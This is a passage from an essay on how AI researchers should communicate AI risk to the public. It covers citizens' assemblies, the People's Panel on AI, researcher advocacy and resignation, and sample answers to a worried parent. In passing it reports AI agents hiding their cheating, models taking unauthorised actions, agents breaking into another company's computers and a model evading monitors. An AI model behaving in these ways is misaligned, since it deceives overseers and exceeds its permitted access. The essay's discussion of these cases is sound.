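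Many people in the labs share Bessent's reason, but it is an objection to America stopping alone. The signatories had asked for a way to make everyone slow down together. A full answer would have explained why no such arrangement could work, and there may be a good explanation. An expert consulted for CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that an agreement could be harder to reach than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

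The administration did impose some restrictions. Over the summer it had forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks under export controls, and it had delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials were evidently willing to believe that a model could be dangerous in the wrong hands. They accepted experts' warnings that were consistent with competing against foreign rivals, but disregarded those that implied slowing down.

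Researchers' stance seems to have had little effect on this decision. The labs' senior scientists were more united in public than they had been over SB 1047, and the government still refused. Officials cited competition with China, a concern that would probably have prevailed even if every AI researcher had signed.

Industry money is harder to assess because companies warned of the danger while lobbying against some rules meant to address it. Alex Bores, a member of the New York Assembly, told his followers that technology firms have long said one thing publicly and paid lobbyists to do "the very opposite". He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI says that it is developing safeguards that governments do not yet require. A company can want an international agreement and object to a particular state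 law without contradicting itself, but legislators who hear its scientists' warnings and then meet its lobbyists may reasonably discount the warnings. Baum had expected companies to sow doubt about the danger, but they can also admit the danger and still oppose a particular rule.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that goes much further than the signatories did. It would ban AI that surpasses human cognition and can resist attempts to shut it down. It would also halt the development of "advanced" AI until a new federal body had set safety rules. In September, before the bill was introduced, the progressive news site Common Dreams reported on a Data for Progress poll in which 68% of likely voters, including 63% of Republicans, supported the proposal.

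Sanders openly relied on researchers. Common Dreams reported that after Coxon resigned, Sanders wrote that even the people building AI concede it may endanger humanity. But he and Casar had announced their proposal the week before the resignation, so Coxon's posts can't have caused it, though they gave it far more publicity. Earlier warnings may have contributed to the proposal.

Anger about data centres had also made voters more receptive to the researchers' warnings. William Lawrence, a Democratic candidate for Congress in Michigan, won his party's nomination partly by campaigning on voters' fears about data centres. He then cited the warnings to call for a pause on both AI models and data centres. He said even a 5% chance of disaster was too great, and gave as examples a bioweapon, an authoritarian takeover and an AI hacker that wrecked the economy.

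The poll suggests that voters are much less divided by party than their leaders are. The bill's backers are on the left, and the administration that rejected a pause is Republican. However, the poll asked about a general proposal, and Republican voters might have answered differently if the question had mentioned China.

### What a few chosen cases cannot prove

People remember BSE and Cumbria because the experts were wrong, and governments rarely commission inquiries into reassurance that turned out to be justified. In 2008 some people feared that a new particle collider at CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists published their reasons for thinking it safe and switched the machine on, and the fear faded. Experts' reassurance would look far more reliable if it were judged by cases like this one.

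The cases also cannot separate the effects of experts' dismissive manner from those of their mistakes. British officials and the scientists who advised the Cumbrian farmers were overconfident and wrong, and people might have forgiven the overconfidence if the beef had been safe and the ban had ended in three weeks. Isolating the harm done by dismissal would require cases in which experts dismissed a fear without giving reasons and were right.

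No one can know what would have happened in Cambridge in 1976 without the citizens' panel. According to Cambridge Day, eight other American cities and two states passed their own laws on recombinant DNA. A historian could compare places that used such panels with places that left the matter to scientists, but that wouldn't settle whether panels suit a technology controlled by companies rather than universities.

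## Arguments about how researchers should respond

Researchers who want to avoid repeating what happened in Cumbria could conclude that they should explain more, listen more, warn sooner, say less, or refuse to take part. Each of these responses has defenders in the dispute over AI. Their arguments depend partly on facts and partly on claims about what experts owe other people, which surveys can't settle.

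### Correcting mistakes

The argument that researchers should educate the public has three premises: researchers understand AI systems better than most people do; many people have false beliefs about these systems, which lead them to make bad decisions; and anyone who can easily correct a harmful mistake should do so.

Many experts accept the second premise. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews with 25 scholars from fields that included computing, literature and AI ethics. They said popular stories present AI either as the answer to all the world's problems or as a threat, and all of them found this unhelpful. These were the scholars' impressions of what the public hears, and the study did not measure what the public believes. Politicians make similar claims. *Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025) quotes Britain's science secretary telling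 Parliament that in the past "a fearful public have failed to fully grasp the potential for innovation".

The first premise is weaker than it looks. In the London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 3.8% of answers about researchers' greatest worry concerned the difficulty of explaining what AI systems do. "We still lack a strong theoretical framework for what happens inside an AI," one respondent wrote. Another 1.6% questioned whether the experts themselves understand the technology. Researchers can explain how they trained a model, but they can't guarantee how the next one will behave. Surveys also suggest that many of the public's worries don't come from ignorance, so knowing more would not remove them.

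Someone who favors educating the public can accept all this and still argue that researchers owe people accurate information, whether or not it calms them. But researchers who correct only frightening mistakes are doing public relations. To meet this obligation, they must be just as ready to correct comforting ones, such as the common belief that AI systems can only do what humans tell them to do.

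### Sharing decisions

In 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said on American television that "there's no way a nonindustry person can understand what is possible". In *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens' assemblies can help*, Stilgoe (2024) replied that if AI is going to be the next industrial revolution, as Schmidt believes, it is too important to leave to technology companies.

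Stilgoe and the other London authors call for public dialogue. The argument for dialogue is that many concerns are about what AI is for, who controls it and who is left worse off, and that knowing how to train a neural network gives nobody special authority on these questions. Researchers should therefore listen, and the people affected should share in the decisions.

In the London survey, for example, O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers cared less than the British public about whether AI systems explain their decisions. Neither group is necessarily making a technical mistake. If a more accurate system is harder to explain, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up so that a person refused a loan can find out why, and that decision depends on what people value.

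In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore criticises a statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed in July 2026. The signatories urged economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act on AI, and mentioned society only as a beneficiary. Landemore proposes starting with a quick worldwide consultation through chatbots, since several already reach around a billion people a month. Online discussions between people would follow, then citizens' assemblies, the last of them global. She admits that AI models might distort what people tell them, because the models' apparent values are often more extreme than the average person's.

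One objection to citizens' assemblies is that some questions are factual, and an assembly cannot find out by discussion whether a model will evade its monitors. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* largely accepts this. It argues that assemblies are poorly suited to analysing a technical incident or choosing an emergency response, but could decide beforehand what officials may do in an emergency. They could also decide how much risk is acceptable and for whose benefit. For that they would need an estimate of the risk, which researchers disagree about.

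Another objection is that a small group cannot represent a whole population. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* calls such groups "lossy representations" of the public, a computing term for compressed copies that lose detail. Supporters can reply that decisions made inside a few companies leave out far more people.

The most serious practical objection is that the people in charge may listen to the public and then do what they had already planned. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. According to Stilgoe, participants voted on statements such as "the AI should not be toxic" and could add their own. Landemore reports that a model trained on the results was less biased in some areas than Anthropic's standard one. Yet in January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution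 for Claude, written by a small internal team with input from a few outside experts and the model. OpenAI paid ten teams to test ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support".

### The People's Panel on AI

In November 2023 the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. A series of public events called the AI Fringe ran alongside it. Connected by Data, an organisation that campaigns for communities to have a say over data, arranged for ordinary people to attend the Fringe and give a verdict on it. The organisers had six weeks to design and run the project.

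Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI* describes a panel whose members were chosen by lottery. It reports that twelve people met on Zoom for a two-hour introduction, though a later account counts eleven. Some knew nothing about AI beforehand or had only a vague fear of robots taking over. Over four days in London they questioned expert witnesses, listened to the Fringe's discussions, tried AI tools and talked one-to-one with scientists. Professional facilitators ran the panel's own discussions.

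In Connected by Data's *Involving the public in AI policymaking* (2024), a panel member named Janet recalls that members woke at three in the morning to write down questions for the next day. In one session, somebody suggested to them that ordinary citizens can't understand AI, but Janet thought the panel could still ask, "What's the value? Does society want it?"

On the last day the panel presented seven recommendations to government, industry, universities and civil society. In one, it called for a safe transition to working with AI that left nobody behind, and made specific proposals on training and taxes. This struck a listener from the technology world, who had heard so much talk of danger and slowing down. Another listener found it "very humbling" to hear members ask how AI would affect their jobs or a disabled neighbour. But the panel does not show that the public cares little about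 extinction, because the Fringe's organisers had set out to discuss AI's present effects on society as well as existential harms.

The panel's influence on policy is hard to find. The organisers of the AI Fringe say that some issues raised there appear in the government's response to the consultation on its AI white paper, but many speakers besides the panel raised issues that week. Public Voices in AI's *How to build the AI-enabled society that different members of the public* criticises the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan for leaving out experts in public involvement and the groups they work with. A committee of MPs recommended more public dialogue on AI in 2016, but O'Keeffe found no such language in the government's 2024 statements on AI policy.

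The panel had more effect on people who already favoured public involvement. Its members spoke at an industry conference on digital ethics, and three of them met representatives of eleven businesses. They also advised the Public Voices in AI research project on an online comic and on a workbook for organisations that want to consult the public. According to Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI*, that project then paid for a separate advisory panel of six members of the public.

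In March 2026, Jeni Tennison, the head of Connected by Data, chaired the first meeting of a new advisory panel at the Government Digital Service (GDS). However, GDS (2026) describes the panel as "not a governance body" and acknowledges that it cannot represent everyone affected by AI in public services.

The People's Panel showed that people with little technical knowledge can form considered opinions about AI within a week. However, it reported to an audience, and nobody was obliged to respond. By contrast, the residents who reviewed DNA research in Cambridge in 1976 reported to a council that then had to vote.

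California has since held a larger public consultation on AI. *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026), from the California Governor's Office, describes a plan to invite ideas from all residents online, then choose a smaller group that reflects the state's workforce to discuss them. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) reports that the ideas with the most support were to hold AI companies accountable for harm, protect people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and set rules for safe use. One participant wanted companies to test models for bias before release. Newsom's office says the recommendations will help guide policy, but the report came out in October, too recently to tell whether they will.

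### Giving notice of danger

One argument for public warning is that whoever first notices a danger has a duty to tell the people it threatens, just as a lodger who smells gas should tell the others in the house. On this view, the duty applies to researchers at frontier labs because they see new AI systems before anyone else does.

In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Ishual and Bagiński write that many people who joined the labs to make AI safer think the race between labs is unacceptably likely to end in human disempowerment or extinction, and would prefer a ban. Ishual and Bagiński want these people to say so publicly. Otherwise, outsiders may assume that people so worried about safety would work at the labs only if they thought the race acceptable.

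One weakness of the comparison with gas is that other people in the house can check for it by smelling the air, while nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way. False alarms frighten people and make them less likely to believe the next warning.

A defender can reply that a warning doesn't require certainty, but the person giving it should separate what they have seen from what they infer. When Bengio told the UN Security Council that AI agents had altered their answers to hide their cheating, he was describing events that investigators could check. His claim that the companies "offer no convincing technical solutions" was a judgement, and his fears about future systems were a forecast. All three may be worth hearing, but they warrant different degrees of confidence.

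Some people who share the public's fear of AI worry that spreading it could make the AI race worse, because governments may want to be the first to own something so powerful. Landemore (2026) is more hopeful in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. Landemore and Tang compare the race to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which the hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each is tempted to leave and catch a hare. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter goes after the hare only when he stops trusting the others to stay.

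If the story fits AI, a warning will do the most good when each side can also check that the others have slowed down. Landemore and Tang want independent evaluators to inspect the labs and a global citizens' assembly to act as a witness everyone can trust. But the story assumes that each government would rather be safe alongside its rivals than ahead of them. A government that would rather be ahead has no reason to slow down, even if it can check that the others have.

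### Keeping to what one knows

Those who argue for restraint say that the members of a field share the public's trust in it. A machine learning researcher who makes confident claims about the economy, China or the fate of humanity relies on that trust in areas where they have no special knowledge. If the claims are wrong, the public may stop believing other machine learning researchers, even about subjects those researchers understand.

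In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four roles scientists can take when advising on policy. He illustrated them with a visitor looking for somewhere to eat. A "pure scientist" would only tell the visitor about nutrition, while a "science arbiter" would answer factual questions. An "issue advocate" would recommend one restaurant, and an "honest broker" would describe all the restaurants and let the visitor choose. Pielke considered all four roles legitimate, but he objected to "stealth" advocacy, in which scientists promote a policy while pretending only to report facts.

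Pielke's scheme gives less support to researchers staying silent than people sometimes suppose. He contrasted an approaching tornado, where everyone wants to survive and a good forecast settles what they should do, with the debate over abortion, which no scientific finding settles. He thought that when people's values conflict or the facts are very uncertain, scientists who take part should choose openly between advocacy and brokering. Decisions about AI usually involve both problems.

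An honest broker on AI might set out several options, such as outside inspections, legal liability, a negotiated slowdown and no new rules. The broker would explain what each would probably achieve if the risk is low and if it is high. This is hard because researchers disagree about what the options would do. Pielke thought a committee with varied opinions could do this better than one person.

O'Donovan and colleagues propose a different kind of restraint. They object to asking researchers for predictions of catastrophe, but they want researchers' range of opinions "nurtured and made public".

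Critics of restraint can point to experiments in which advocacy damaged scientists' credibility less than many of them fear. They can also argue that nobody is an expert on human extinction by AI, so if everyone who lacked expertise kept quiet, the public would hear mainly from company press offices and people who know less. A defender of restraint could answer that researchers may speak about such things as long as they say where their expertise stops. That is a reasonable rule, but following it doesn't require them to keep quiet.

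### Refusing, reporting or resigning

People who help build something dangerous have a stronger duty than people who merely know about it, and they can change their own work without waiting for a government. If so, a researcher who believes their own project is dangerous cannot fulfill that duty by signing a statement.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises against working at frontier labs, even on safety. It argues that the labs mainly produce research that hastens superhuman machines, and calls helping them "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make". Bengio made a similar appeal to lab researchers in October. The argument works only if the danger is high and the job adds to it. Someone who rejects either premise has no reason to leave on these grounds, though they might still refuse a particular project, such as a surveillance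 system.

The usual objection to careful people leaving AI labs is that careless ones will replace them, and nobody inside will notice when something goes wrong. In the discussion *Do you think it would be better if no one who worked*, a commenter thought it useful for some safety researchers to have access to what happens at the top labs, and doubted that their work was merely "ceremonial". But knowing about a danger helps only if the employee can stop it or tell someone who can.

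In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to their systems. If they keep that promise, there will be less need for worried employees to stay as witnesses. But Landemore and Tang point out that evaluators who are hired by the labs and use the labs' own definitions of risk will not reassure a rival.

Benton left Anthropic to join one such evaluator, METR, because he thought competition pushed every frontier company to invest too little in safety. He could keep using his expertise, but evaluators have far fewer jobs than labs. Employees who stay at labs can also have an effect by acting together. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, partly in response to mounting concern that included the July statement by lab employees. Both companies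 were reportedly also working on more powerful models.

Reporting suits employees who are unsure how serious a problem is, since they can describe what they saw and let someone else judge it. The recipient must have the power to investigate, and the person who reports must be protected. Otherwise, an employee may have to choose between staying silent and losing their job.

### A parent's question

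Suppose a mother meets an AI researcher at a school event and asks whether AI could end her children's future. She might be thinking of extinction, or of a daughter who will never find work, so the researcher should first ask. She says she has read that AI could kill everyone. Here are some bad answers:

| | Researcher who thinks the risk is low | Researcher who thinks the risk is high |
|---|---|---|
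| Dismissive | "You've been watching too many films. It's just software." | "Obviously. Anyone who's been paying attention knows that. I wouldn't bother with a college fund." |
| Lecturing | "A language model learns to predict the next word from patterns in text. Once you understand that, you'll see there's nothing to fear." | "You need to read about instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on. Then you'll see why I'm right." |

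In the dismissive replies, the high-risk researcher agrees with her fear but is as contemptuous as the other researcher, and neither gives her reasons. The lectures contain true statements that don't support the lecturers' conclusions. For example, a system that learned by predicting words can still break into a company's servers, and an argument that AI might resist being switched off doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. Both lecturers also assume that her problem is ignorance.

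A researcher who thinks the risk is low could say this instead:

> "I don't expect it to. I'd put the chance of AI killing everyone this century below one in a hundred. That's a judgement, though, and some people I respect would say one in ten or more. AI needs people to run its power stations and make its chips, so I think we'd see trouble coming and stop it. But that only works if we do stop it. AI agents broke into another company's computers this year, so I want outside inspectors in AI companies now. If the inspectors found systems hiding what they were doing, and the companies carried on anyway, I'd be much more worried. You should know that a technology company pays for some of my research. I do think your children may have a hard time finding work, and I wish I knew what to tell them to study."

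One who thinks the risk is high could say:

> "It could, and it worries me a lot. I'd say there's about a one in ten chance in the next ten years. Nobody can measure that, and some very good researchers think I'm wrong. Companies are trying to build systems much cleverer than we are, and nobody has a reliable way to make those systems do what we want. They're also racing each other, which leaves less time to find one. But I still think your children will probably grow up, and I'm saving for my own children's education. Governments could make the companies slow down together. I'd worry less if someone found a way to control these systems that held up when outsiders tried hard to break it. I work for one of the companies and own shares in it. I think I can do more good there than outside, but you may disagree."

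Their estimates differ more than tenfold, but both researchers can be honest, and neither treats the mother as foolish. The first doesn't promise that her children will be safe, and the second doesn't tell her that they are doomed or that clever people will surely fix the problem. She can also see that they disagree about whether people would notice the danger and stop it in time.

The first researcher has to mention inspectors because the low estimate depends on people acting. A commenter on *Safety researchers should take a public stance* who also thought the odds were low explained that they were not the odds for a world "where we sleepwalk into oblivion without any response". If people relaxed because of such an estimate, the risk could rise above it.

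### Four rules for answering

Researchers should give their reasons and say how uncertain they are. Giving reasons lets people check them, which education is supposed to make possible. Stating uncertainty shows where researchers' expertise ends, as defenders of restraint want. When experts disagree, researchers should say what the disagreement is about, not just that it exists.

Researchers should disclose their interests, whether they are warning the public or reassuring it. Members of the public can't inspect an unreleased model, so they have to rely partly on what researchers tell them, and they need to know what those researchers stand to gain or lose.

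A third rule is to answer the strongest form of the worry. This follows from the argument for dialogue, since a researcher who has listened should be able to restate the fear in words the other person accepts. Explaining that a chatbot feels no hatred doesn't answer someone who fears a powerful system with a badly specified goal. Likewise, saying that "new technology always creates new jobs" doesn't answer a father who fears that his son's job will disappear years before the new ones arrive.

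Finally, researchers should distinguish how likely a harm is from how urgent it is. An unlikely harm can be urgent if it would be irreversible and safeguards take years to build, while a likely one can sometimes wait if people could easily repair the damage later. Researchers who mention only likelihood or only urgency may be misread, since "it's unlikely" can sound like an argument that nobody needs to act, and "it's urgent" can sound like a prediction of disaster.

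### Where the positions conflict

A researcher cannot follow all five positions at once. Someone who resigns loses access to the systems they wanted to warn people about. People who oppose a ban have little reason to accept someone who campaigns for it as an honest broker on the question. Reporting a danger may mean breaking a confidentiality agreement, and publishing the details of a security flaw may help attackers.

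Education can also distort dialogue. Members of a citizens' panel need experts to explain the technology, but whoever chooses those experts can influence the verdict. The organisers could invite experts who disagree, though they would still have to decide which opinions to include.

The field can avoid some of these conflicts by dividing the work, so that some researchers teach, some advise governments and others campaign or resign. Dividing the work doesn't help an individual researcher decide whether to accept the result of a public dialogue. Suppose a citizens' assembly hears all the evidence and votes to develop AI as fast as possible. A researcher who thinks this could kill everyone must either respect the vote or keep warning and refuse to do the work. A researcher who thinks the risk is tiny would face a similar choice if the assembly banned a system the researcher believed could save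 many lives.

The choice is harder because no one knows how soon dangerous AI might arrive. Citizens' assemblies in many countries could take years, and Landemore proposes starting with chatbots because there may not be that much time. But her quicker consultation would depend on the companies whose power people want to discuss. A researcher who expects dangerous AI within two years has a reason to accept that dependence, or to skip the consultation and warn of the danger. One who thinks the danger is decades away can wait for a slower process that the companies do not run.
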